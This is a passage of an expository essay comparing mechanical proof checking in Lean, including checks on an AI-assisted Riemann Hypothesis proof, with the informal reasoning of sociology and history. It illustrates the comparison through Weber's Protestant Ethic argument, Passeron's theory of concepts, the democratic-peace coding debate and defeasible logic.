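# Machine checking of arguments in sociology and the humanities: why it fails and what can be checked

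## What a proof checker does, and what an argument in the human sciences looks like

A proof checker is a computer program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from stated axioms by fixed rules. Mathematicians have used such programs for decades, and AI companies now run them on proofs too long for anyone to read. Sociologists, historians and literary scholars argue from evidence to conclusions, sometimes over hundreds of pages, but no program can currently accept or reject their arguments in this way, so other scholars have to read and judge them.

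There are two main explanations for the difference. The first is that the subject matter itself is the obstacle. A word like "capitalism" takes its meaning partly from particular historical cases, and whether one event caused another depends on circumstances that nobody can list in advance. The second is that scholars leave premises unstated and terms undefined, and a more careful author could repair much of that. Careful rewriting would achieve little if the first explanation is right, but would bring machine checking closer if the second is. Each may also be right about different parts of the same argument, and the way to find out is to examine a real argument step by step. Max Weber's account of how Protestantism contributed to modern capitalism is a good candidate because its steps are unusually explicit. Before turning to it, this section describes what a machine does with a proof.

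### How Lean checks a proof

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the way a greengrocer stacks oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla*, twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on the proof for four years and said they were 99% sure of it. Hales wanted more certainty, so he set out to have a machine check the proof, a project that ran from January 2003 to August 2014.

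Much of this work now happens in Lean, a programming language that Microsoft developed in the early 2010s, at first to verify software. Users have to formalise the theorem and its proof, which means rewriting them in a language whose symbols and rules of inference are fixed in advance. The statement of the theorem becomes a "type", roughly a specification, and the proof becomes an object that has to meet it.

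Lean users rarely write a proof object by hand. They write short commands, and a large part of Lean, the elaborator, expands these into a full proof object in which every application of a rule is explicit. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the object step by step. For example, if the object contains a proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A, one rule lets the two combine into a proof of B. The kernel checks this step by unfolding the definitions and confirming that A is the same expression in both places, regardless of what A is about.

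Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel as "untrusted search". A command may come from a famous mathematician or from a language model's guess, and it makes no difference, because a bad guess produces an object that the kernel rejects. (For the same reason AI companies can use the kernel's verdict as a training signal.)

Whether a step in non-formal reasoning is good depends on its content and context as well as its logical form. "The street is wet, so it has rained" is a decent inference on most mornings but a poor one just after the street-cleaning lorry has passed, though the words and the form are the same. Most reasoning in sociology, history and everyday life is of this kind.

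### Four criteria and the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which bear on how the prime numbers are spread among the other numbers. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code in place of a conventional proof. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, made up of volunteers and developers, declared full confidence in it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They went through four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out as questions nine days earlier on his blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

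**The statement is correct.** Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, contains a one-line definition of the hypothesis. In ordinary notation it comes to this:

> For every complex number *s*: if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* ≠ −2(*n* + 1) for every natural number *n*, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

It takes some number theory to see that this is the right sentence. The numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on are zeros that Riemann knew about and meant to exclude. The formula has *n* + 1 because natural numbers in Lean start at 0. The clause about 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, while a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Mathlib therefore assigns one by convention, and the clause keeps that convention out of the theorem. The kernel can't confirm any of these points. For the first criterion, the communities rely on experts in Lean and in number theory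 having vetted the definition. Those experts judged its fidelity, which is whether a formal statement means what the original statement meant.

It is easy to make small mistakes when stating a theorem in a proof checker's language. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. This version is false because it lets a, b and c all be 0, though it looks right and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. People would discover this error because nobody could prove the statement. An error that makes the statement easier to prove than the intended theorem is worse, because the proof can succeed and the error can go unnoticed. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a set of guidelines for people who believe they have proved something, warns that anyone can name a complicated statement "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove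 it, even though it is a different, easier claim.

Fidelity is also harder to establish when a statement depends on many definitions. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence that Axiom formalised the statement correctly is that its system proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. This evidence is indirect, and a person still has to judge how strong it is.

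Sometimes the mismatch between paper and code is obvious. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code, and by Buzzard's count the code for around 38 does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. A reader who saw only that the code had passed would wrongly believe that the machine had verified the proof of the conjecture.

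To check that the code compiles, someone has to run the whole library through Lean and get no errors. This is mechanical but can require a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people compiled the library and got the same file of raw proof.

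**The code proves that statement.** Lean lets authors redefine ordinary symbols, so a theorem may look like the Riemann Hypothesis but mean something else. To rule this out, community members wrote a separate file containing the statement and importing only Mathlib. Comparisons by two independent programs then showed that the statement in that file is identical to the theorem that Alpöge's library proves.

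**The proof is valid.** The kernel checks this. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) contains a running log of the checks at MIT. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written kernel called nanoda accepted the exported proof, a file of more than 60 gigabytes, in just under 28 minutes, and a second one called con-leche took about three minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the same company as the proof, so it helps that the communities also reported acceptance by several checkers, including Lean's official kernel.

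Proof checkers are software and have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that Lean's official kernel accepted because of a missing check. The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, another checker, because of a separate bug, according to the developers' postmortem, which the forum user skybrian reposted as *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers fixed the kernel within about an hour of the report.

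The general remedy is to have different people write kernels in different programming languages, so that a false proof has to pass all of them. This helps less when the kernels are not independent. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's bug because its author had ported that part of the code. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, also come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

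Checking a proof with more kernels does not help meet the first criterion, however. The Lean Language Reference's official guide, *Validating a Lean Proof*, describes increasingly strict checks, up to those meant for a malicious author, and still lists human error in the theorem statement among the risks that remain after them.

A valid proof also doesn't require anyone to understand it. Alpöge said he was releasing the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians can accept the theorem today and spend years working out why it is true. Historians probably wouldn't accept an explanation they didn't yet understand, because understanding is most of what they want from one.

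### Weber's argument in six statements

Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, published *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* as two essays in 1904 and 1905 and revised it in 1920. He wanted to know where a peculiar attitude had come from: that a person ought to work hard and earn more as a duty, with enjoyment of the money almost beside the point. His answer starts from the Calvinist doctrine of predestination, on which God has decided before anyone's birth who will be saved. It is a narrative causal chain, an explanation in which each event or state is said to help bring about the next. In brief:

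1. Predestination makes salvation unknowable and unearnable. *(semantic)*
2. Believers grow anxious about their election, that is, about whether they are among the saved. *(causal)*
3. Pastors teach them to read success in a calling as a sign of election. *(both)*
4. Believers work methodically and consume little. *(both)*
5. This conduct becomes a general norm, the "spirit of capitalism". *(both)*
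6. That spirit helps modern capitalism to rise. *(both)*

A causal step claims that one thing helped cause another, and evidence about what happened, or what would have happened otherwise, counts for or against it. A semantic step, such as calling a pattern of conduct "ascetic", depends on what the words mean. Two historians can agree on how much a Puritan merchant worked and how little he spent but still disagree about whether his conduct was ascetic, and more records of his conduct will not settle the disagreement.

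Six short sentences leave out most of Weber's book, so they may already misrepresent it before anyone translates them into a formal language. The first statement is close to the text. Weber takes the doctrine from the Westminster Confession of 1647 and infers that God's decree is fixed, that no merit can alter it, and that no church or sacrament can help. He is interpreting a document, partly by logic, and is not yet claiming anything about what people did.

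The second introduces causation. Weber writes that the question of one's own election *must* sooner or later have arisen for every believer. He is reconstructing what a person would feel under such a doctrine (in Talcott Parsons's English translation, an "unprecedented inner loneliness"), and he does not present a body of testimony that most believers felt it. Calvin, Weber says, was not troubled by the question because he was sure of his own salvation. The summary reports Weber's "must have" as plain fact, which makes the claim sound better supported than it is.

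The third statement, "Pastors teach them to read success in a calling as a sign", compresses the most. In his chapter on the religious foundations of asceticism, Weber describes pastors who told worried believers that they had a duty to consider themselves chosen, and that they should work without rest in their calling to gain that confidence. Good works could not earn salvation, but they were a means of "getting rid of the fear of damnation". The idea that profit might show God's favour comes mainly in the next chapter, where Weber draws on the English minister Richard Baxter. Baxter told his readers that if God shows them a lawful way to earn more, they should not choose the less gainful one. This is advice about duty, and a reader has to interpret it further to find a doctrine about signs. Weber also mentions that Baxter had drifted from strict Calvinism, so the pastor who best illustrates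 the third statement is not the best representative of the first. The third statement fairly summarises Weber's conclusion, though he does not state it in any single passage. The step is causal because the teaching answers the anxiety, and semantic because it depends on what a "calling" is and what counts as a "sign".

In the fourth, Weber claims that the teaching changed behaviour, which is a causal claim, and describes the new behaviour as methodical and ascetic, which is a semantic one. He concludes that people who earn steadily and spend little accumulate capital, through what the translation calls an "ascetic compulsion to save".

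The fifth statement contains two claims. The first is that a way of life spread from religious communities to people who did not share the religion. The second equates that way of life with the "spirit of capitalism", which Weber introduced early in the book through Benjamin Franklin's advice to tradesmen that time is money and credit is money. Near the end, Weber argues that the essential content of Franklin's attitude is the same as that of Puritan asceticism, minus the religious basis. Whether the two are the same in essentials is a judgement about descriptions. If a reader rejects it, the argument fails at this step, however good the evidence that the conduct spread.

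The word "helps" matters in the sixth statement. Weber says that asceticism did its part in building the modern economic order, but he dismisses as a "foolish and doctrinaire thesis" the view that capitalism as an economic system is a creation of the Reformation. Replacing "helps" with "caused" would therefore produce a different claim, even if it went by the same name. Weber also grants that people pursued profit in ancient Babylon, China and India, and he limits his claim to *modern* capitalism. This makes the step semantic as well as causal, because its truth depends on how one distinguishes modern capitalism from earlier forms.

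For this argument to meet the four criteria, specialists on Weber would have to agree that some formal version of the six statements means what he meant, as number theorists agreed about one line of Mathlib. Somebody would have to write that version in a language that a program can process, and confirm that its conclusion is the sixth statement with "helps" intact. A valid proof would also need rules that permit the move from a pastor's teaching to a merchant's conduct, and it is not obvious what those rules would be or who could set them.

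## Terms whose meaning depends on historical cases

Lean's kernel can confirm that a term is the same expression throughout a proof, but not that an author means the same thing by it each time. This rarely causes problems in mathematics, because a definition settles everything that a proof may use about the term. Weber's argument uses "spirit of capitalism" in its fifth and sixth statements. A historian might accept the fifth with Benjamin Franklin's sense of duty in mind, and the sixth with ordinary business ambition in mind. A proof checker would accept her argument because the symbol is the same in both statements, although her reasons for accepting them concern different things.

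The French sociologist Jean-Claude Passeron argued that the main concepts of sociology and history cannot be defined once and for all, because no definition can replace the particular cases that give them their meaning.

### Semi-proper names

In the 1960s Passeron wrote well-known studies of French education with Pierre Bourdieu. In the 1980s he analysed texts by Weber, Marx, Durkheim, Braudel and many others to see how they supported their claims, as he recalled in *A propósito de una ciencia histórica como la sociología* (2010). He presented the results mainly in *Le raisonnement sociologique* (1991, revised 2006).

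The argument starts from the contrast between definite descriptions and proper names. A definite description, such as "the first president of the United States", picks out one thing by listing features that only it has. A proper name, such as "George Washington", picks out the man without listing any features, and would still refer to him even if historians turned out to be wrong about most of his life. Passeron took this contrast from the philosopher Gilles-Gaston Granger. According to Plutniak, in *À distances raisonnables des structuralismes*, Granger observed that the elements of a formal system have no individuality beyond the features that describe them. Definite descriptions are therefore enough for a formal system, but people also need names to talk about history.

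Passeron added the semi-proper name, a concept that is general in form but keeps its reference to particular historical cases. His examples include "feudalism" and "fascism". "Feudalism" has general features, such as lords who grant land in return for military service, but scholars learned the word from medieval western Europe and keep checking it against that case. Plutniak notes that Passeron sometimes stressed the act of pointing at a case and sometimes described these concepts as mixtures of pointing and description.

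Japan shows why it is hard to define feudalism without pointing to historical cases. Suppose a historian defines it as the grant of land to vassals in return for military service. Many seventeenth-century samurai received a stipend in rice instead of land. To decide whether Japan still counts as feudal, she will probably go back to France and England and ask how much the land itself mattered there. She will then base the definition on what she concludes about those cases, and the next unfamiliar society may force another revision. This is why Passeron denies that any historical concept has a definition that exhausts its cases, as one can list the members of a set without omission or repetition.

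She could stipulate a meaning and refuse to revise it, and a program could then process the term. But the existing literature on feudalism would not be about feudalism in her sense, so somebody would have to judge which of its findings carry over, which is again a question of fidelity.

Passeron thought that the same problem affects statistics, where categories look safer. *Passeron and the epistemology of the social sciences*, the editor's preface to the English translation of his book, describes his discussion of library surveys. Such a survey may report what "women" or "young people" read. The figures cover only those who registered with a library or used one, and Passeron warned against extending the results to women and young people outside the library. Checking the word "women" in a dictionary would not reveal this mistake, because the word has its usual meaning throughout.

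### Why Passeron puts sociology outside Popper's model

Karl Popper held that a scientific theory has to forbid something. "All swans are white" forbids black swans, so one black swan refutes it. Popper also distinguished strictly universal statements, which cover every place and time, from numerically universal ones, which cover a finite set of things in some region and period. He wanted the laws of science to be strictly universal.

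Passeron argued that sociologists' generalisations never meet that standard. In *L'espace wébérien du raisonnement naturel* (1992), he discusses Weber's remark that fortunate people are rarely content with their good fortune and also want to believe they deserve it. A rich man who doesn't care whether he deserves his money does not refute this, because "rarely" allows exceptions. Exceptions limit such a claim, but its author has usually not said how many would refute it.

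Passeron also argues that Weber could not hold other things equal when he compared cases. After *The Protestant Ethic*, Weber studied China, where he found many conditions favourable to capitalism but neither capitalism nor anything like Puritanism, much as in an experiment with one ingredient removed. But to describe Confucianism, he had to describe the scholar-officials, their relations with the court and with trade, and the magic of the peasants they looked down on. Puritanism, similarly, was tied to much of the history of the West, so Weber ended up comparing China with the West. Passeron thinks the comparison did strengthen Weber's causal claim, but also made both settings part of it.

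He concludes that nobody can refute a sociological theory in Popper's sense, but not that sociology is unscientific or that all interpretations are equally good. Researchers can choose comparisons well or badly, and he wants them to look for counterexamples because an exception often suggests a better interpretation.

### Open, contested and stretched concepts

Other philosophers and social scientists have found different reasons why a term may not keep one meaning. Some of these problems are much easier to fix than others.

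The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in his paper "Verifiability" (1945). People define a term with certain possibilities in mind, and a case can arise that they never considered. Suppose a substance looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, but gives off a new kind of radiation. The old definition does not settle whether it is gold. Waismann distinguished this from vagueness, which a sharper rule can fix, as when a law replaces "child" with "person under 14". No rule can anticipate every case. He contrasted such terms with those of geometry, where the lengths of a triangle's three sides describe it completely.

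Chemical terms have open texture too, as Waismann's example of gold shows, but it causes trouble less often in chemistry than in history. A chemist may work for a lifetime without meeting a sample that is hard to classify as gold or not, whereas comparative historians often meet cases that their definitions don't clearly cover, partly because they look for them.

In "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie described terms over which people disagree for good reasons and will go on disagreeing. Such a term names a valued achievement with several parts, and its users look back to a shared model but rank the parts differently. His best-known example is "democracy". One person thinks it is mainly the power of a majority to choose and remove governments. Another thinks it is mainly the equal chance of every citizen to reach high office, and a third thinks it is mainly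 the active participation of citizens in political life. Giving each of these its own word would remove the ambiguity, but the three people would then argue about which word names real democracy, because calling a country democratic is also praise.

In "Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics" (1970), the political scientist Giovanni Sartori describes a careless mistake he calls concept stretching. A concept with many defining properties applies to few cases, so an author who wants to cover more cases should give up some of the properties. An author stretches the concept by covering more cases while still reasoning as if it had all its old properties. One of Sartori's examples is "participation", which in writing about democracies meant taking part voluntarily. In a one-party state, the word may also cover citizens whom the party has marched to a rally. An author can choose a wider sense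 that ignores whether people came willingly, but then can't use earlier findings about people who did.

Passeron similarly held, according to Plutniak, that analysts who want to compare more things have to adopt looser criteria, and that a large enough gap between case and type changes the nature of the reasoning. The archaeologist Jean-Claude Gardin, his opponent in a long dispute over formalisation, replied that people reason in the same way however general their terms are. On Sartori's account, the problem is largely bad writing. An author can avoid stretching a term by listing its properties and checking them at each use, and software could probably help with the checking.

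### When people take up the concepts that describe them

Unlike gold, which stays the same when chemists redefine it, people sometimes change when social scientists describe them, so wide use of a term can make it less accurate.

Sociologists interpret people who already interpret their own lives, and those people can then pick up the sociologists' concepts and act on them. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens called this the "double hermeneutic" in *New Rules of Sociological Method* (1976). Hermeneutics is the study of interpretation. Giddens later gave divorce as an example. Couples who marry today generally know that many marriages end in divorce, which affects how they think about marriage, whether they marry and what they agree on beforehand. A sociologist who studies them is studying people whom earlier research has already influenced. Weber's book has had a similar effect. Many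 people now describe themselves or their parents as having a "Protestant work ethic", so a survey about such attitudes will partly pick up the book's influence.

The philosopher Ian Hacking described a "looping effect" in which experts classify people, the people respond to being classified, and the experts then have to revise the classification. His main example was multiple personality. In his account, a few psychiatrists in the United States began to diagnose it around 1970, in patients who typically had two or three personalities. Patients and therapists learned what to expect from books, television and each other, and within about a decade the average number of personalities was 17. A definition based on the early patients would have described the later ones badly.

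Claims subject to either effect can still be checked, because a researcher can date the term, as in "multiple personality as psychiatrists diagnosed it in 1975". The dated term is stable, but it covers only part of what most readers wanted to know about.

### What a threshold does to "war"

Political scientists have gone further than most scholars in replacing such words with explicit rules. An example is the democratic peace, the claim that democracies do not go to war with one another. Some political scientists consider this claim the closest thing to a law in the study of international relations.

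To test it, somebody has to decide what counts as a war and what counts as a democracy. The Correlates of War project, which J. David Singer founded at the University of Michigan in the 1960s, requires at least 1,000 battle deaths for a war between states. For democracy many researchers use the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10, and count a country as democratic from 6 or 7 upwards. The claim then becomes roughly this:

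> Since 1816, no two states that both scored at least 6 have fought each other with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

The coding rule clearly succeeds in making the claim testable. A program can check the claim against a database in seconds, and a single pair of countries that contradicted it would refute it.

It also changes the claim. Britain and Iceland confronted each other over fishing rights several times between 1958 and 1976, and their ships rammed one another, but almost nobody died. In 1954 the United States organised the overthrow of Guatemala's elected government, with far fewer than 1,000 battle deaths. Guatemala should worry someone who believes in the democratic peace because they think democracies respect one another and negotiate their disputes, but it doesn't affect the coded claim.

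When a conflict's death toll is near the threshold of 1,000, a small error in the count can decide whether it qualifies as a war. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, when both had elected governments. India reported 527 dead, and figures for Pakistan run from about 450 to several thousand, so the total may be just below 1,000 or well above it. Researchers can rely less on a single threshold by repeating the analysis with others. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden, for example, records armed conflicts from 25 battle deaths a year. If a finding holds at both 25 and 1,000, the choice of threshold probably did not produce it.

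Ido Oren's "The Subjectivity of the 'Democratic' Peace" (1995) argues that today's criteria for coding a country as a democracy partly reflect who America's friends and enemies were. Before the First World War, leading American political scientists, among them Woodrow Wilson, admired imperial Germany as an advanced constitutional state. After the two countries fought, American scholars' standards shifted towards features that set Germany apart from the United States. If Oren is right, the finding that democracies rarely fight each other partly follows from the coding criteria. "Democracy" would then be a semi-proper name even when it is measured on a numerical scale, which lets researchers apply the criteria consistently but doesn't show where they came from.

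### The Popperian case against Passeron

The Brazilian lawyer and philosopher Sérgio Tarbes makes the most direct attack on Passeron, first in *Uma Crítica Popperiana ao Raciocínio Sociológico de Jean-Claude Passeron* (2018) and then in English in *A Popperian Critique of Jean-Claude Passeron's 'Sociological Reasoning'* (2024). Because Passeron's propositions are full of words like "never" and "cannot", Tarbes uses Popper's method, deriving consequences from them and looking for counterexamples. Passeron holds that sociologists can state their final results only in natural language, that sociology cannot accumulate knowledge around a shared framework, and that it can only observe and never experiment. Tarbes takes him to mean that natural language rules out both the framework and the experiments.

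Darwin set out his theory in natural language in *On the Origin of Species*, and it has organised biology ever since. The biologist John Endler tested one of its consequences on guppies, small fish whose males have coloured spots. He kept ten populations without predators for six months, and the number of spots rose sharply. He then added dangerous predators to four populations, weak predators to another four and none to the last two. Males living with dangerous predators had fewer spots after five months and fewer still after fourteen, while in the other populations the number kept rising until it levelled off. The theory had predicted these results, and the experiment could have contradicted it.

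Tarbes also cites an experiment on people. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told 95 students about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, and asked which would record more days on which over 60% of the babies were boys. The correct answer is the smaller hospital, because small samples vary more. Only 21 students chose it, while 21 chose the larger one and 53 said the two would be about equal. The experiment needed only ordinary English and simple arithmetic, and anyone can repeat it. Economics, meanwhile, is a social science that uses a lot of mathematics. Tarbes concludes that the social sciences may have trouble with experiments and with accumulating knowledge, but that natural language is not the cause.

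He is right about language, and there is a stronger case for his view than the one he makes. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is a historical individual, with a beginning and an end, and that its name works like a proper name. If so, "guppy" refers to a particular case at least as firmly as "feudalism" does, yet Endler's experiment still worked. A reference to a place and a time doesn't protect a claim from refutation either. "Nobody in this village owned a car in 1900" is only numerically universal, and a single car owner would refute it. The word "rarely" protected Weber's remark about fortunate people, and a bolder author could have replaced it with a percentage.

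But Tarbes deliberately leaves out the other half of Passeron's position, which is that sociologists study situations that never recur under exactly the same conditions. Endler had ten populations, and Kahneman and Tversky could always find more students, but anyone studying the Reformation has only one case. Better definitions would not remove this obstacle, because it has little to do with vocabulary.

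Passeron had already answered critics who pointed out that living things have a history too. He replied that evolution takes place under universal laws that scientists know. Societies also depend on those laws, but they have a history of their own, for which nobody has found universal laws. He presents this as a fact about current knowledge, then adds that sociologists should not expect to find such laws in future. His short reply gives little reason for that stronger claim.

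David Teira, a Spanish philosopher of science, is more sympathetic to Passeron, but his criticism is in some ways more damaging. In *¿Cuál es el espacio argumental de las ciencias sociales?* (2010), he accepts that social scientists have to use informal arguments whose reach depends on context, but doubts that many people deny it. Teira says Passeron argued against the Vienna Circle and Popper, although philosophers such as Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel had recognized the problems with the old formal picture of science by about 1960. Meanwhile, researchers had found a way around the lack of a neutral vocabulary by building models of data that do not presuppose the theory under test. Teira's example is the economist Steven Levitt, who searched thousands of answer sheets from Chicago schools for patterns suggesting that teachers had altered their pupils' answers.

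This example shows that a shared vocabulary exists for some questions. Two researchers with opposite theories of education can agree on whether a pupil ticked B. Calling a pattern of answers "cheating" requires a further inference, but that could be tested too. When the city retested suspected classes under supervision, their scores fell. Passeron's second proposition, that no unified language for describing the historical world can exist, may still be true, since agreement about answer sheets doesn't help researchers agree on what counts as asceticism. But a researcher only needs a language good enough for the question at hand, and whether one exists has to be settled case by case.

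### "Spirit of capitalism" in the fifth statement

Weber recognized this difficulty. At the start of his chapter on the spirit of capitalism, he writes that the phrase can only refer to a "historical individual", a set of connected elements in history that scholars group together because of their cultural significance. He declines to define it by genus and distinguishing feature, and expects to reach a satisfactory definition only at the end of the investigation. Until then, he provisionally defines the spirit as an attitude that seeks profit rationally and systematically, in the way that Benjamin Franklin illustrates. This definition includes a proper name, as Passeron would predict.

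To check the fifth statement, a researcher would have to replace the example of Franklin with criteria. She might count a merchant as having the spirit if he worked steadily, kept accounts, reinvested most of his profits and spent little on himself. She could then go through ledgers and wills from, say, 1550 to 1750 to see whether this conduct spread from Puritans to other people. Historians could make further progress by disputing her results with evidence from other ledgers.

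Weber, however, discusses a hard case for these criteria, the Augsburg banker Jakob Fugger. When a colleague urged him to retire, Fugger replied that he wanted to make money as long as he could. He worked steadily and reinvested on an enormous scale. He was also a Catholic, and he died in 1525, years before Calvin published anything on predestination. If Fugger meets the criteria, the spirit existed before the doctrine that supposedly helped to produce it, which casts doubt on the fifth statement. Weber excludes him on the ground that Fugger showed commercial daring and a personal inclination, whereas Franklin thought that earning was a duty.

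This may well be the right distinction, but ledgers do not record it. The researcher would have to add a criterion about duty and apply it to letters, sermons and advice books, which competent readers can interpret differently. If she derives the criterion from Puritan writings and then finds that the spirit of capitalism closely resembles Puritan asceticism, her definition has guaranteed the result. To avoid this, she could fix the criterion using only secular businessmen before reading Baxter. The fifth statement could then turn out to be false, but Weber's defenders could reply that her criterion had missed what he meant.

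## Translating the steps of an argument into logic

A proof checker accepts a step in an argument only if the step's logical form guarantees the conclusion, and most steps in historical writing don't have such a form. Weber's step from the pastors' teaching to ascetic conduct is one example. Even if historians agreed on criteria for every term in his argument, and so picked out the same anxious believers and ascetic merchants, they could still disagree about whether the teaching is a good reason to expect the conduct.

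### Good inferences without a logical form

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars thought that people make good inferences of this kind all the time. One of his examples, in "Inference and Meaning" (1953), is "It is raining, therefore the streets will be wet." Logicians have usually replied that the speaker left out a premise, such as "whenever it rains, the streets get wet", and that the conclusion follows by form alone once the premise is added. They call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. Sellars disagreed. He thought that someone who knows what rain and streets are is already entitled to the inference, and that the general sentence only puts into words a rule the person was already following. He called such inferences material because their content makes them good.

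Anyone who hears that California is west of New York can conclude that New York is east of California. The meanings of "west" and "east" make this a good inference, and a logic that ignores the meaning of every non-logical word has no rule for it. Robert Brandom built a theory of logic on such inferences, beginning with *Making It Explicit* (1994), and Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024) sets out a recent version. In Brandom's theory, logic helps people discuss their reasons but doesn't determine which reasons are good. The word "if", for example, lets people state an inference they already make, so that others can question it.

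If Sellars's opponents are right, a good historical argument is a valid argument with some premises left out, and a patient author could supply them for a program to check. On Sellars and Brandom's view, somebody has to judge that the inference is good before writing the missing premise, so a program that checks the completed argument can't help with that judgement.

*The Uses of Argument* (1958), by the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, describes the parts of everyday arguments in more detail. In his best-known example, a speaker concludes that Harry is a British subject because he was born in Bermuda. The "warrant" for this step is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, and the "backing" for the warrant is the nationality law. The speaker should add "presumably", because Harry's parents may both have been foreigners, or he may have become an American. Toulmin thought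 that backing differs from field to field. A lawyer can look up a statute, but a historian has no equally definite source for a warrant such as "frightened people tend to obey their clergy".

The inference about Harry is defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable given what the speaker knows, but a further true premise may force him to withdraw it. In general, A may support C even when A and B together do not. In the Topos Institute's example, "it's a cat" is a good reason to think "it has four legs" until one learns that the cat has lost a leg. Deductive logic is monotonic, which means that if some premises guarantee a conclusion, they still guarantee it when more are added. Mathematicians can therefore rely on an old theorem without rereading everything published since. Historians have to keep reading because a letter in an archive may force them to withdraw an inference that was reasonable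 before they read it.

In an example from Brandom, each added condition reverses the conclusion. If I strike a dry, well-made match, it will light. If the match is also in a very strong electromagnetic field, it won't. If it is in the field but inside a metal cage that blocks the field, it will. If the room also has no oxygen, it won't. One could write all these conditions into the premises, but it is hard to say when the list would be complete.

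### From the pastors' teaching to the believers' work

Here is a simplified version of the step from Weber's second and third statements to his fourth. Weber did not say "every", but the word keeps the logic simple.

> Every believer is anxious about election.
>
> Every believer has learned from a pastor that success in a calling is a sign of election.
>
> Therefore, every believer works methodically and consumes little.

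A proof checker would reject this. An anxious and well-instructed believer who spends his days in a tavern would make the conclusion false while both premises stayed true, and nothing in the form of the sentences rules him out. The obvious repair is to supply the suppressed premise as a universal law:

> Anyone who is anxious about election, and has learned that success in a calling is a sign of election, works methodically and consumes little.

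Any believer is anxious, by the first premise, and has learned about the sign, by the second. The law then implies that he works methodically and consumes little, which is the conclusion. A student could write this proof in a few lines of Lean, and the kernel would accept it.

The law is almost certainly false. It covers everyone who has ever been in this position, so one Puritan who stayed idle is enough to refute it, and some people surely responded to the fear of damnation with despair. Weber was aware of the problem, and remarks in a footnote that fatalism is the only *logical* consequence of predestination, but that the psychological effect was the opposite because believers were looking for proof of their election.

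The author could weaken the law by adding exceptions for the sick, the destitute and the despairing, but she would face the same trouble as with the match. Or she could narrow it to "if the first two statements are true, so is the third". The argument is still valid, and this premise may be true, but it only restates the step she was trying to justify, so anyone who doubted the step will doubt the premise for the same reasons.

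Most historians would rather say that such people *normally* work methodically. This is plausible and probably close to what Weber meant, but the conclusion no longer follows deductively, since any given believer may be an exception. A program can still check some inferences that use "normally" if the author defines the word precisely.

She might take it to mean "more than half". Suppose 60% of believers were anxious and 60% had learned about the sign. As few as 20% might belong to both groups. If just over half of those worked methodically as a result, the argument would account for little more than 10% of all believers, even though every claim in it was about a majority. A program can verify this arithmetic, and the result is a useful warning. But someone has to supply the percentages, and nobody recorded how many Puritans were anxious.

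She might instead take it to mean "unless there is evidence to the contrary". Raymond Reiter's default logic (1980) has rules of this sort, such as "if something is a bird, conclude that it flies, provided that nothing known contradicts this". A program could apply such a rule to each believer and withdraw the conclusion if it found a record of his idleness. This would confirm that the conclusion follows from the default and the records so far, but not that the default is sensible.

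In each version, the machine checks the easy part of the argument. With the universal law, it verifies a short deduction that no critic of Weber has disputed. Everything they do dispute is in a sentence that the author entered as an axiom. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis used only Lean's three standard axioms, which mathematicians had accepted long before. Weber's argument would need at least one new axiom for each causal step, and each axiom would need its own defence.

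### Computing which arguments survive

Another approach accepts that arguments are defeasible and computes how they stand against one another. In a paper in *Artificial Intelligence* in 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed treating each argument as a point, with no internal structure at all. An arrow from one point to another means that the first argument "attacks" the second, that is, gives a reason to reject it. Here are three arguments about Weber's step:

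- **A.** Baxter taught worried believers to work hard in a calling, so they worked hard and earned more.
- **B.** Baxter warned repeatedly that riches are dangerous, so believers who listened to him would not have tried to earn more.
- **C.** Baxter's warnings concern resting on one's riches and enjoying them, so they are no reason to stop earning.

Weber raises B himself and answers it with C, so B attacks A and C attacks B. The program first accepts the arguments that nothing attacks, which here means only C. It then rejects B because an accepted argument attacks it. The program has now rejected A's only attacker, so it accepts A as well. Dung calls the resulting set of accepted arguments, A and C, the grounded extension.

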